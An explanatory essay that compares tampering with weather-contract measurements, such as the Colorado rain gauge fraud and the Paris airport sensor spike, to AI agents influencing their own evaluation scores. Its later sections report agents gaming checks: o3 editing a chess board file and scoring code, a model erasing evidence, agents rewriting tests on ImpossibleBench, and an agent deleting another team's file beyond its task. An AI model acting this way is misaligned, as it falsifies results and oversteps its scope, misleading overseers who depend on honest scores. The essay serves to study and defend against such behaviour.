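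In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found a large case of this on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of agents. HAL had run nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools. One was made for the benchmark, and the other, Generalist, was for general use. On the 41 tasks that involved the database, Generalist scored 30%, 13 percentage points lower than the benchmark's own scaffold.

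The benchmark grades a conversation only if the agent calls a closing tool or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. Generalist usually sent one last message and exited, and the customer often never replied. Only 51% of its conversations reached the grader, compared with 98% for the other scaffold. When Liu replayed the saved actions through the benchmark's own grading rule, Generalist's score rose to 43% and the overall gap disappeared.

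Most of that rise came from tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, because the correct outcome is an unchanged database. On tasks that required a change, the score rose only from 28% to 33%. But 23 of the ungraded conversations on those tasks contained the right change, so HAL had recorded solved tasks as failures.

Liu recommends printing the share of runs that reached the grader beside every score. A reader who saw "30%, with 51% graded" could work out that the true score lay between 30% and about 79%, depending on how the ungraded runs would have turned out.

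Distinguishing a missing grade from a real zero requires a specific check. *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on changing workloads, checks the grader's output for a line of test results and treats its absence as proof that the tests never ran. This check misses some faults that occur when the tests do run. Two of the benchmark's tasks could not both pass in the same workload because their graders read a file that held only one task's output. The two tasks never passed together in 75 trials, but both graders ran and reported ordinary failures.

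Evaluation software can also make the opposite error and give credit for missing work. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that read a chapter it was supposed to summarise and then stopped without writing anything. The evaluation software marked the empty submission as invalid but still gave it a perfect score.

### What an agent gains from an outage

ISDA's last resort is called no-fault termination, which suits a market where neither party normally controls the weather station. An AI agent, however, can often affect whether its grader runs. It may fill the disk, use up memory or shut down a service the tests need, whether or not it tends to exploit the result. The rule for ungraded runs therefore changes what the agent gains by stopping the grader.

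In a hypothetical example, an agent truly succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, and when the grader is working, it makes no mistakes. In one case, accidental grader outages affect 20 runs at random. In the other, the agent causes grader outages in 20 of its 40 failed runs.

| Treatment of an ungraded run | Score with accidental outages | Score with outages in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 48% | 60% |
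| Void, and left out of the total | 60% | 75% |
| Fallback grader with no errors | 60% | 60% |
| Fallback grader that passes 30% of failures | 62% | 66% |

Counting outages as failures removes any gain from causing them, but it penalizes agents for outages they didn't cause. Excluding outages is fair if they are accidental, but an agent that causes them deliberately gains 15 points. Rerunning the task until it gets a grade has the same effect on average, because the agent can keep replacing failures with new attempts. A fallback grader avoids both problems only if it is about as strict as the main grader, since a more lenient one gives the agent a reason to break the main grader.

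The same incentive arises in training. In the earlier example, two of eight attempts passed, so each failure scored 0.25 below average. Suppose three of the six failures had crashed the grader and the developer voided them. The average of the remaining five attempts is 0.4, so the algorithm discourages the three ordinary failures, which score 0.4 below average, but not the three crashes. Over many rounds, the model would shift from failing normally towards failing in ways that crash the grader.

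Benchmarks mostly handle missing results according to their cause. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that maintain computer systems, does not score a run if the setup fails before the agent starts, and repeats it instead. After that, the agent is responsible for any damage, and it scores zero if it leaves the system so broken that the verifier cannot run. *InfraDev* (2026) gives zero for a missing patch, because excluding it would reward models that give up. It does exclude failures caused by faults in its own software, and counts them separately. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) repeats only runs that failed because of infrastructure, and reports scores with and without the repeats.

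These exclusions can be numerous. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) scored 768 runs by eight agents and replaced another 341 that had ended in failed connections, cancellations or infrastructure errors. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) filtered out about 27% of the trials in its analysis of Terminal-Bench. With this many runs excluded, the rest may no longer represent the original tasks, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that developers should count infrastructure errors even when they exclude them from scores.

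Timeouts are harder to classify, and benchmarks handle them differently. *Accelerate Bench* treats them as the agent's failures. *EverydayBench* (2026) discards an interrupted attempt and retries until one finishes cleanly, which favours agents that tend to stall on hard tasks. Terminal-Bench grades whatever the agent had done when time ran out, and 11.8% of those runs pass. Terminal-Bench's method seems the best default where the work can be inspected, because an agent gains nothing by stalling and keeps credit for a finished job.

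Sometimes the cause of a missing measurement becomes clear only after investigation. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), a supply-chain simulation, 22 of the 288 calls to a DeepSeek model and 8 of the calls to GPT-6 Luna failed in the first round. The simulation recorded each failed call as a decision to order nothing. Luna's failures came from a limit of 20 requests a minute, and they stopped once the researchers' software stayed within the limit. In the next round, seven DeepSeek calls failed because the model used all 12,000 of its allowed tokens on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer. A fair rule would void the failed Luna calls and probably count the DeepSeek calls that ran out of tokens as failures.

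*DynamicMCPBench* (2026) has a separate category for unexplained failures. In a replay of old reference runs against live services, 938 calls completed and 320 failed for undetermined reasons. If an agent is being paid or trained on the outcome, a cautious principal should give runs with unexplained failures no credit until someone has looked at a sample of them.

### Web pages that change or vanish

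A web page can disappear between the day someone writes a task and the day an agent attempts it. *WebFovea* (2026) tested a web agent on 100 public tasks. In 13, the reference answer no longer matched the website or used a different definition, and 16 sites were unreachable from the researchers' network. *WebFovea* suggests storing each reference answer with a dated screenshot of the evidence. Much like synoptic data, the screenshot preserves what the original source showed before anyone revised it. It can be used to check whether the answer was right on that date, but an agent still can't use a page that has disappeared.

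Deciding which tasks to remove as broken takes judgement, and evaluators promoting an agent may judge in its favour. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), one company excluded 55 tasks from a web benchmark as impossible, although many were only difficult. Another made tasks easier, such as by accepting a recipe rated 4.5 stars where the original required five. The paper recommends that the benchmark's owner formally remove any task that becomes impossible and update every earlier score.

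### Regrading old results

Updating a benchmark's earlier scores is similar to correcting weather data, but it can go wrong in different ways. Liu examined three changes to the graders of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

The maintainers announced the first change, a correction for banking tasks, and published scores from before and after it. It still moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The second changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks, without a warning that old and new scores were not comparable. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 saved runs, 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, and two models swapped places in the ranking.

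In the third case, the regrading program misread the format of four saved files from telecom tasks and rebuilt the test environment without the customer's tools. Every replayed action that needed one of those tools returned a "not found" message. The program printed warnings but carried on, again counting missing data as failures, and reported scores 59 to 82 percentage points too low. Liu recommends that such a program stop when too many replayed actions give different results from the originals.

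Regrading also depends on saved records. If they are complete, a benchmark's owner can recalculate every old score under the new rule. Otherwise, keeping the versions separate is safer, as τ²-bench now does for its 2.0 release. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) includes a commitment to archive each earlier version of its benchmark so that old scores remain interpretable.

HAL's maintainers did neither. They confirmed the grading problem within five weeks and added a notice that Generalist's scores are a lower bound, but the old numbers remain. Liu's first audit, published in September 2026, also needed correction. It missed 73 conversations that had reached the grader, and a revised count followed in November.

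A finality cut-off still makes sense for decisions based on a score. If a company chose its software supplier in March on the best results then available, it need not cancel the purchase because of a regrade in July. But the leaderboard should show the July figures, because the next buyer will rely on them.

### Results that arrive months later

Some of an agent's mistakes take a long time to appear. An agent might reorganise a company's billing database in March and pass every test, but introduce a fault that shows only when the accounts department closes the quarter in June.

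A contract could split the fee into two payments, with 70% due when the tests pass and the rest after 90 days, unless the company has had to undo the work. Under ISDA's terms, either party may owe a correction payment, and a fair contract for agents would work the same way. If a test wrongly rejected the work in March and the client used it successfully until June, the client should pay for it.

The contract also needs to specify what counts as evidence. By June, other people and agents will have changed the same database, and their changes may have caused the fault. A narrow rule, such as counting only repairs that an engineer traces to the agent's own change, will miss some faults but leave less to argue about.

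A developer training a model cannot wait as easily for late results. By June the developer may have replaced the model that did the work in March, so there is little point in correcting its reward. The late result is more useful for checking the verifier. If 8 of 100 jobs that passed in March have failed by June, then at least 8% of the passes were false. Before training the next model, the developer can look for tests that would have caught those eight.

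## Tampering with weather measurements and the defences against it

Letting a wrong reading stand is fair only if neither side of the contract can cause the error. Sometimes a person who would gain from a low rainfall total or a high temperature can reach the instrument and make it record one. American prosecutors proved such a scheme in Colorado, and French authorities are investigating a suspected one in Paris.

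### Covered rain gauges in Colorado

The US government subsidises pasture and forage insurance that pays out based only on measured rainfall. The Colorado Sun explains that the programme divides the region into squares 17 miles wide, each with at least four reliable weather stations. A farmer picks two months and a threshold, such as 80% of average rainfall. The policy pays if the measured total is at or below the threshold, even when the grass grew well. Cover of $2,000 costs about $200. The farmer pays roughly half of that, and only at the end of the season.

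Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers farmed near Springfield, Colorado. In *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Colorado describes how they and others tampered with rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017. They covered gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone, cut their wires, and detached the buckets that collected the rain. Jagers' son put a cake pan over the Springfield gauge. By April 2017, technicians had filed more than a dozen repair tickets from sites in Colorado and Kansas.

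They had to reach many gauges because each square has several. If the index were a plain average of four gauges, disabling one for the whole period would cut a normal season's total to 75% of normal, enough to trigger a policy with an 80% threshold. In a season with 20% more rain than usual, the total would still be 90% of normal, so they would have to disable a second gauge.

Weather Service staff noticed that some gauges recorded nothing when storms passed over them, but at first suspected faulty equipment. Investigators at the Department of Agriculture had also seen warning signs in the insurance records, and they contacted the Weather Service in early 2017. The conspirators still collected about $3 million by the end of June.

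A farmhand who had covered gauges for Esch later demanded money for his silence, and Esch paid him repeatedly. In December 2020 the farmhand became the whistleblower in a civil fraud suit. Prosecutors charged the two farmers in 2023, and both pleaded guilty. Esch received two months in prison and Jagers six. They agreed to pay $3.1 million in restitution and $3.5 million to settle the civil claims. They admitted no liability beyond their guilty pleas. The farmhand said the tampering went back to at least 2010, but time limits on prosecution hampered the government's inquiries into other years.

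### Two warm evenings in Paris

Polymarket previously settled bets on Paris's daily high using a single sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. Euronews (2026) places it near the airport's perimeter. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), its readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April and by 5°C on 15 April. On the second evening, the reading had fallen from a peak of 18.8°C to 16.9°C before it rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes.

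NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader bet $119 that 18°C would not be the high on 15 April and made a profit of $21,398. The trader paid about half a cent for each $1 of possible payout, a price implying that 18°C was almost certain. The afternoon peak of 18.8°C would normally round to 19°C, so the bet presumably relied on a report that had shown 18°C. The stake was 20 times the trader's typical bet, and the trader later deleted the account. DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* describes another account, less than 30 days old, that bet $735 on a high of 21°C on 6 April and won nearly $14,000.

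There is good evidence that someone interfered with the sensor. Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police, citing physical findings on an instrument and the sensor data. No other station in the area recorded the spike of 15 April.

The evidence about who did it is much weaker. Euronews calls the popular story about a hair dryer an unverified rumour. A profitable bet does not show that the winner heated the sensor, because a trader watching live readings might have bought as soon as the temperature began to rise. The exact times of the trades would help test this explanation.

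Polymarket switched to a station at Le Bourget airport on 19 April. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by ANJ, the French gambling regulator. According to a Bloomberg article carried by Claims Journal, Météo-France said at the end of August that the investigation was still going on. In July, ANJ ordered French internet providers to block Polymarket's website, partly because some bets appeared to be rigged. Polymarket (2026) said it would challenge the order and that it had blocked trading from France since November 2024.

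### When tampering pays

For someone who cares only about money, tampering is worthwhile if:

p × G > C + q × F

Here G is the payout, p is the chance that the tampering works and the bet pays, C is the cost of the bet and the tampering, q is the chance of punishment, and F is the penalty.

The $119 bet returned $21,517, including the stake. Someone planning such a bet as a fraud might spend $200 on the stake, a portable heater and the journey. With no risk of punishment, the plan would be worth trying even with a 1% chance of success.

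Suppose the plan has a 50% chance of success and a 10% chance of leading to a $50,000 penalty. The expected payout is about $10,760 and the expected cost is $5,200, so the tamperer gains about $5,560 on average. The table shows how much each term would have to change, with the others fixed, for the average gain to fall to zero. Only the payout comes from the Paris case.

| Term | Starting value | Break-even value | Defences that change it |
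|---|---|---|---|
| Payout, G | $21,517 | $10,400 | Position limits, payout caps |
| Chance of success, p | 50% | 24% | Secure stations, checks before payment, backup instruments |
| Cost, C | $200 | $5,760 | Fences, locks, more instruments to reach |
| Chance of punishment, q | 10% | 21% | Surveillance, identity checks, informants |
| Penalty, F | $50,000 | $105,600 | Fines, restitution, prison |

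### Limiting what a tamperer can win

A position limit restricts how many contracts one trader may hold, and a payout cap restricts how much a contract can pay. In the example, either would work if it kept the tamperer's total payout below $10,400.

A limit on each account achieves little if one person can open several accounts. ANJ found that Polymarket's platforms for French and European users had no system for verifying their identities. Even with identity checks, a trader could hold the maximum position on several exchanges that use the same station.

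Limits also restrict honest hedgers. A farmer with $100,000 of crops at risk gets little protection from a contract capped at $10,000. An exchange could exempt people with a real weather risk, but limits with that exemption would not have stopped the Colorado scheme, because farmers carried it out.

A tamperer's profit also depends on the formula that converts temperature into money. The Paris spike raised the recorded high from 18.8 to 21.9°C, or by 5.6°F. Under CME's method for American cities, this would raise the day's average by 2.8°F and change the value of a degree-day future by at most $56. Matching the Paris trader's profit would take more than 380 futures, a conspicuous position in a market that averaged about 20,660 temperature contracts a month in 2024. The Polymarket bet cost only $119 because a single degree decided the whole payout.

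CME's Tokyo method, which averages 24 hourly readings, is even harder to influence with a brief burst of heat. A burst that raised one reading by 5°C would raise the day's average by only about 0.2°C.

### Forecasts that do not reward sabotage

Another approach is to change the payment rule so that nobody gains from causing a bad outcome. Peng Shi, Vincent Conitzer and Mingyu Guo studied this in *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* (2009). In their model, an organiser pays people for forecasts and prefers some outcomes to others. For example, a company might ask its staff whether a product will be ready on time. The payment rule is "principal-aligned" if no forecaster can gain by making the outcome worse for the organiser.

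Suppose an employee reports a probability *r* that a product will be on time. A standard rule pays $1 minus the squared error, which is 1 − (1 − r)² if the product is on time and 1 − r² if it is late. An employee who believes the true chance is 30% does best by reporting 30%, and expects to earn $0.79. But an employee who can delay the product can earn $1 by reporting 0% and then causing the delay.

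Adding a $1 bonus for an on-time release removes this incentive. The honest employee now expects $0.79 + 0.3 × $1 = $1.09, while the saboteur still gets $1. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so an honest report still earns the most on average.

Principal-aligned rules can be expensive because every employee who could cause a delay needs a large enough stake in success. Shi, Conitzer and Guo prove that, with *n* forecasters, such a rule can cost the organiser on the order of *n* times as much as one that ignores sabotage.

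A weather market cannot use this solution because its traders bet against each other. One side gains from a higher reading and the other from a lower one, so no bonus can give both a stake in the same temperature. The exchange wants an accurate reading, whatever the temperature, so it has to limit the sums at stake and protect the measurement.

### Fences and spare instruments

Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurance policies, told DL News that someone with a portable heat source can raise a weather station's temperature reading by several degrees in a few minutes without leaving an obvious trace.

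A fence or locked compound makes the sensor harder to reach and tampering less likely to succeed. It has to stand far enough away that it doesn't cause errors by shading the instrument or blocking the wind. According to The Colorado Sun, it is impractical to fortify the hundreds of gauges scattered across the western United States. Some are already inside airports, while others stand alone on open grassland or on volunteers' land. After the fraud, Weather Service staff discussed fencing the Springfield site.

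Polymarket's move to Le Bourget changes the odds only if that sensor is harder to reach. The bets still depend on one station.

Backup instruments help because the tamperer has to falsify more than one reading. A station with three thermometers could report the middle value, so heating one would hardly change the result. If each attempt to heat a thermometer succeeds half the time, and the tamperer has time to reach only two, both attempts succeed 25% of the time, which is still just above the break-even chance in the table. The thermometers must also stand well apart, because a heater might otherwise warm all three at once.

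The Colorado farmers succeeded even though each square had several gauges, but they needed helpers, one of whom later informed on them.

### Checks before and after payment

A check on the data lowers a tamperer's chance of success only if it catches the false reading before settlement. A later check can still lead to punishment, or to repayment if the contract allows it. In Colorado, the repair tickets and the investigators' suspicions did not stop the insurance payments, and in Paris the suspicious readings decided the bets.

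Comparison with neighbouring stations would have shown that the Paris spike was unusual. Humidity also fell sharply, as it would if someone heated the air around the sensor. Warming air from 16.9 to 21.9°C without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter, for example from 60% to 44%. A dry, warm wind could do the same, so the drop in humidity supports the suspicion of tampering but would not be enough to prove it alone.

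Such checks work less well against small changes. The software in the earlier screening example flagged readings more than 5°F from the value that neighbouring stations implied. The false Paris high was 5.6°F above the genuine one, so it would only just have been flagged. A tamperer could instead have added 1°C (1.8°F), which is enough to change the result of a bet on whole degrees and well within the normal difference between stations. Minute-by-minute readings make a sudden jump easier to see, but slow heating might still go undetected.

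Neighbouring stations are also a poor guide if someone has tampered with them too, because several blocked rain gauges will all show no rain. The conspirators in southeastern Colorado could cover the gauges, but they couldn't hide the storms, which exposed the fraud.

Kalshi added such checks in August 2026, when it announced its partnership with The Weather Company. According to Claims Journal, the firm's screening draws on government observations and more than 400,000 personal weather stations. One of its executives said readings must also pass a "meteorological smell test".

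Because the screening happens before payment, it lowers the chance that tampering succeeds. Kalshi's daily temperature contracts settle on the National Weather Service's report rather than the screened data, so the screening probably protects mainly the hourly contracts. These need the protection more, because someone tampering with one hour's reading does not have to push it above the day's existing high.

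As part of the partnership, The Weather Company also plans to show Kalshi's probabilities to some users of its website and app, so it has some commercial interest in the success of the contracts whose data it checks. Publishing the original and corrected readings side by side would let traders check its decisions.

### Penalties and informants

Criminal law makes tampering less attractive by adding the risk of a penalty. The Colorado farmers collected about $3 million and later agreed to pay $6.6 million. Ignoring the prison terms and the cost of the tampering, a scheme with those figures is profitable on average if the chance of getting caught is below about 45%. The settlement also came almost seven years after the payouts, which weakened the penalty further.

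A large fine deters little unless detection is likely. Investigators in Colorado could not treat everyone who was paid as a suspect, because the false drought readings also benefited honest farmers in the same grid squares. On a betting site that does not check identities, investigators may not know who collected the winnings.

Informants raise the chance of punishment. American law lets a private person sue over fraud on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The Colorado farmhand died before the case ended, and his estate received about $500,000, or 14% of the civil settlement. A scheme that needs several people gives each of them a reason to claim such a reward or to demand money for keeping quiet. Someone who heats a single sensor alone has no accomplice who could do either.

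### A secure station or a nearby one

The station safest from tampering may be a poor match for the loss a buyer wants to cover. Suppose a farm's losses have a correlation of 0.9 with readings from a gauge in the next field and 0.8 with readings from a guarded airport. By the earlier formula, moving the contract to the airport raises the uncovered share of the variance from 19% to 36%. The farmer gets no direct benefit from the extra security.

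The seller does benefit, and should be willing to charge less for a contract that the buyer cannot influence. Using the average of several gauges is a compromise. The gauges are closer to the farm than a distant airport is, and falsifying one of four by 4°C moves the average by only 1°C.

Kalshi's square-kilometre contracts, introduced in November 2026, could suit a farmer, or a construction crew that loses money if rain interrupts a concrete pour. They also cover an area much closer to places that the customer controls.

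The risk of tampering with a contract on the weather in a small square of land depends on how that weather is measured. Few squares of that size contain an official station. If the contract settles on an estimate calculated from surrounding stations and radar, one false reading has a limited effect, but the estimate may miss a shower that soaks the site. If it settles on a private station inside the square, basis risk is small, but the station may stand on the contract holder's own land. Comparing its readings with those of other private stations nearby would help, provided the contract holder didn't install those as well.

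The trading method provides some protection against tampering. According to CDC Gaming, the user asks for a price and market makers (firms that stand ready to trade) respond with offers. They can refuse or charge more when someone requests a large bet on one small area. But requests from honest and dishonest farmers look much the same, since both own land in the square and want the same cover. Kalshi could reduce the risk by keeping payouts small and settling these contracts on estimates that no single instrument dominates.

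### "Not readily susceptible to manipulation"

American futures exchanges, including Kalshi, may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". A second rule requires them to be able to prevent manipulation and disruptions of cash settlement through surveillance and enforcement, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don’t Predict (and Those Who Do)* explains. Neither rule covered the Paris market, because the bets took place on Polymarket's overseas exchange, which NPR describes as unregulated.

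In March 2026 the CFTC's staff issued an advisory on how the standard applies to event contracts. According to Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, the advisory focuses on contracts whose outcome one person or a small group can decide, such as a bet on a referee's call. Bloomberg Government's *CFTC Offers First Guidance on Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the agency asked exchanges to consult it before opening markets that might be vulnerable to manipulation.

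InGame reports that the CFTC also published more than 150 questions for public comment. The agency asked how to determine whether an event contract is readily susceptible to manipulation and, in a question reprinted in *2026 Membership Book FINAL* (2026), how to combine position limits across similar contracts. Combined limits matter for weather because one false reading could decide several hourly and daily bets at once.

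In June the CFTC proposed a rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), on when event contracts are contrary to the public interest. Its general factors include threats to market integrity and the exchange's ability to administer the contract. The test covers contracts that involve particular activities, such as war, gaming and unlawful acts, so an ordinary temperature contract would normally fall outside it. The older manipulation standard therefore remains the main safeguard.

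PTG (2026), a group of trading firms, supports the proposal. It endorses the CFTC's preliminary view that contracts on aggregate outcomes with objective settlement are unlikely to be contrary to the public interest. It opposes "mention" markets, which pay if a particular person says a particular word, because that person can decide the result.

A temperature contract settles on a published number, which one person could change by tampering with the thermometer, even though nobody controls the weather. When an exchange applies the manipulation standard to a weather contract, it should therefore consider who can reach the instrument as well as who can influence the event.

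To apply the tampering condition, the exchange could estimate the least it would cost to falsify each station's reading and the chance of catching whoever did it, then limit each trader's combined winnings from all contracts that use the station. The limit would be low for a sensor beside a public road and could be much higher for one inside a guarded compound with independent backups.

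## Agents that can influence their own score

A trader cannot make a city warmer, so an exchange can treat any influence a trader has on a temperature reading as suspect. In contrast, a principal uses an AI agent to change something, such as a file, a database or the temperature of a room, and the agent's score should rise when it does so well. Evidence that an agent caused its own high score therefore does not prove that it manipulated the score, and an investigator also has to find out what the agent changed.

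### Outcome, measurement, record and rule

Suppose an agent runs the cooling in a computer room and earns a point for every hour the recorded temperature stays below 75°F. It can raise its score by acting on any of four targets.

| Target | Computer room | Programming task |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Turning up the cooling | Repairing the bug |
| Measurement | Cooling only the air around the sensor | Writing code that works only when it detects a test |
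| Record | Changing 78 to 74 in the temperature log | Changing "fail" to "pass" in the results file |
| Rule | Raising the limit to 80°F | Deleting or weakening a test |

The principal wants the agent to act on the outcome. Acting on any of the other three to raise the score is reward tampering. Whoever interfered with the Paris sensor, for example, acted on the measurement.

Agents have also tampered with records. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes an internal OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to use particular software, then inserted code to erase evidence of how it reached its answer.

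In some tasks the outcome exists only as a record, as a flight booking exists only as an entry in an airline's database. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model had to beat Stockfish, a far stronger chess program. It never won a fair game. In 88% of runs it hacked the game's software instead, for example by editing the file that stored the board, which was the only place the position existed. For such tasks, the principal has to specify how the agent may change the record, because a direct edit can leave the same position in the file as a legal move.

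### Hard cases

If the computer room's sensor reads 3°F too warm, a room at 73°F shows as 76°F and the agent loses a point it has earned. If the agent recalibrates the sensor, its score rises because the measurement is more accurate. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines tampering with a measurement as pushing the relationship between the true state and the reading outside the range the designer intended. Recalibrating the sensor is not tampering by that definition, because it brings the relationship back inside the range.

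An agent can bias its score even when every repair it makes is correct. Suppose the room has ten sensors, five reading 2°F too warm and five reading 2°F too cold, and the score depends on their average. The errors cancel, but if the agent repairs only the five warm sensors, the average reads 1°F too low, which helps the agent stay under the limit. An investigator should therefore ask whether the agent would have made the same repairs if they had lowered its score, and look for faults that it noticed and left alone. A simpler rule is to let the agent report faults and have someone else repair them.

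Programming agents face the same problem when a test is wrong, as many SWE-bench tests are. An agent may be right to edit a test to match the instructions, but a principal who accepts the edit without checking it lets the agent set the criterion it is scored by.

Copying an answer is harder to classify. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a test task using information the designers did not mean it to have. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug might find the project's own later fix and copy it. A customer who only wants working software may be happy with the result. But a benchmark is supposed to measure whether the agent can repair bugs, and the copied fix gives no evidence of that.

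An agent can also do harm when it changes only the outcome and leaves the measurement alone. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test in which an agent had to free space in storage shared by several software teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The measurement of free space was correct, but the agent had gone beyond what the task allowed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. If the scope is written down, an outsider can use this definition to decide many cases by reading the rules, without guessing the agent's intentions.

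### When some rewards are false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked what an agent can learn when some of its rewards are wrong. In their model, each state *s* of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1, which reflects what the designer wants. The agent sees only an observed reward:

observed reward = C(s, true reward)

The corruption function C leaves the reward unchanged in states where the measurement works. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In that state, C gives 1 whatever the true reward is.

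The paper measures failure by regret, which is the true reward an agent misses compared with an agent that knew everything from the start. Its impossibility result concerns the case in which C could be anything. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any world, and construct a mirror image in which every true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r*.
2. Adjust the corruption function in the mirror image so that every state shows the same observed reward as before.
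3. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both.
4. If it collects 80 points of true reward over 100 steps in one world, it collects 20 in the other.

Every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. A robot that distrusts the shower and bakes cakes instead has no better grounds for its choice, because the reward for cakes might be the false one.

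Learning therefore requires some limit on the corruption. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues assume that some states are safe, with rewards that are certainly true, and that at most *q* of the other, risky states are corrupt. They also assume an easy world, with no traps, many high-reward states, and the freedom to stay in any of them. Even so, two sensible kinds of agent can fail almost completely. One maximises the observed reward, and the other uses it only as evidence about the true reward. With 25 risky states, either can end up losing 0.96 points per step out of a possible 1.

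They fail because the robot learns what the shower is worth only while standing in it, where the sensor is broken. The remedy is to get evidence about a state from outside it. For example, a person in the kitchen could tell the robot that standing in the shower is worthless. The paper proves that an agent can learn every true reward if each state has at least one safe observer, or if each has more than 2*q* observers, of which at most *q* are wrong. In the second case, the correct observers form a majority. If one observer may be corrupt, three are enough.

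### Neighbouring stations as observers

A settlement agent uses outside evidence in much the same way when it compares Heathrow's temperature with Northolt's. But Northolt's thermometer gives only an estimate of Heathrow's temperature, so the comparison can miss a small error. The theorem assumes that every sound observer reports the exact value of the state in question. Three separate thermometers on one site come closer to meeting that assumption. For a travel agent program, the equivalent might be to check one booking in the airline's records, on the customer's card statement and with the hotel.

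The number of observers an agent can corrupt matters as much as the total number of observers. The Colorado farmers got around a system with several gauges per square because they could reach more than one. An agent that controls the machine running its tests may be able to corrupt all of them with a single change, in which case fifty tests offer no more protection than one. Judges built on similar language models are not fully independent observers either.

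The 2017 paper assumes that the corruption in each state is fixed. It leaves open what happens when the agent's own actions can change the corruption, as in tampering.

### Designs that remove the incentive

According to a 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an incentive to tamper with how it is rewarded if it can and if doing so would raise its reward. Their main example is a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. The designer wants the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the reward program mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the program. The grid also has two switches that change what the program rewards. An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets the switches so that both rocks and diamonds are rewarded, then collects both.

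One solution is for the agent to judge all its plans by the current reward rule, including plans for after the rule changes. The agent then gains nothing by flipping a switch that changes the rule. The parties to a private weather contract can do something similar by fixing the index formula on the day of the trade.

The agent's response to a correction depends on how it expects to behave later. If it foresees that a new rule would change its behaviour, it has a reason to protect the old one, so in the example it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though it will always follow the present rule, it has no reason to resist or cause a change, so it passes the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

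Alternatively, the agent can try to learn what the user wants through a process whose expected result it cannot influence. It then has a reason to seek better information. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent might forcefully interrogate the user. It may also ignore a genuine correction if it misunderstands how users give corrections.

These designs protect the rule but not the measurement, so an agent could still tape a picture of a diamond to its camera. The 2019 paper suggests basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of what its camera shows, because an agent that taped up the picture knows there is no diamond behind it. But the reward program has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which is difficult with a large language model.

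The proofs need further assumptions, such as that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions. They also do not establish whether the reward is a good one, so basis risk remains. Reinforcement learning from a verifier's verdicts does not itself include any of these designs, so it also reinforces tampering that scores well.

### How often agents cheat

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes runs in which models changed the scoring code, looked up the reference answer or falsified the time their program took. The best-documented model, o3, cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in roughly 30% on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because agents could read the whole scoring program, which made it easier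 to bypass and may have given them the idea. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different supporting software.

o3 often recognised that its behaviour was wrong. METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Adding an instruction not to cheat made almost no difference on the task METR tried. When the prompt presented that task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 90%. METR knows of only one comparable case among the people who tried its tasks, although they earned more for higher scores.

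METR had to search its records for cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tasks in which a passing score shows that the agent cheated. It alters tests from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, so that they contradict the written task. In one version, a single expected answer is wrong, so a function that should return 2, for instance, has to return 3 to pass. In the other, two tests require different answers to the same question. The agent is instructed to follow the written task, leave the tests alone and stop if a test is faulty, so it can pass only by breaking these instructions. Each version has 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench.

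GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests contained one wrong answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong answer. Zhong and colleagues sorted the cheating into four kinds. Agents changed the tests, changed how the program compares two values, gave different answers to the same question on successive calls, or recognised a test and treated it as a special case. The first two act on the rule and the other two on the measurement. The Claude models mostly changed the tests, whereas GPT-5 and o3 used all four kinds.

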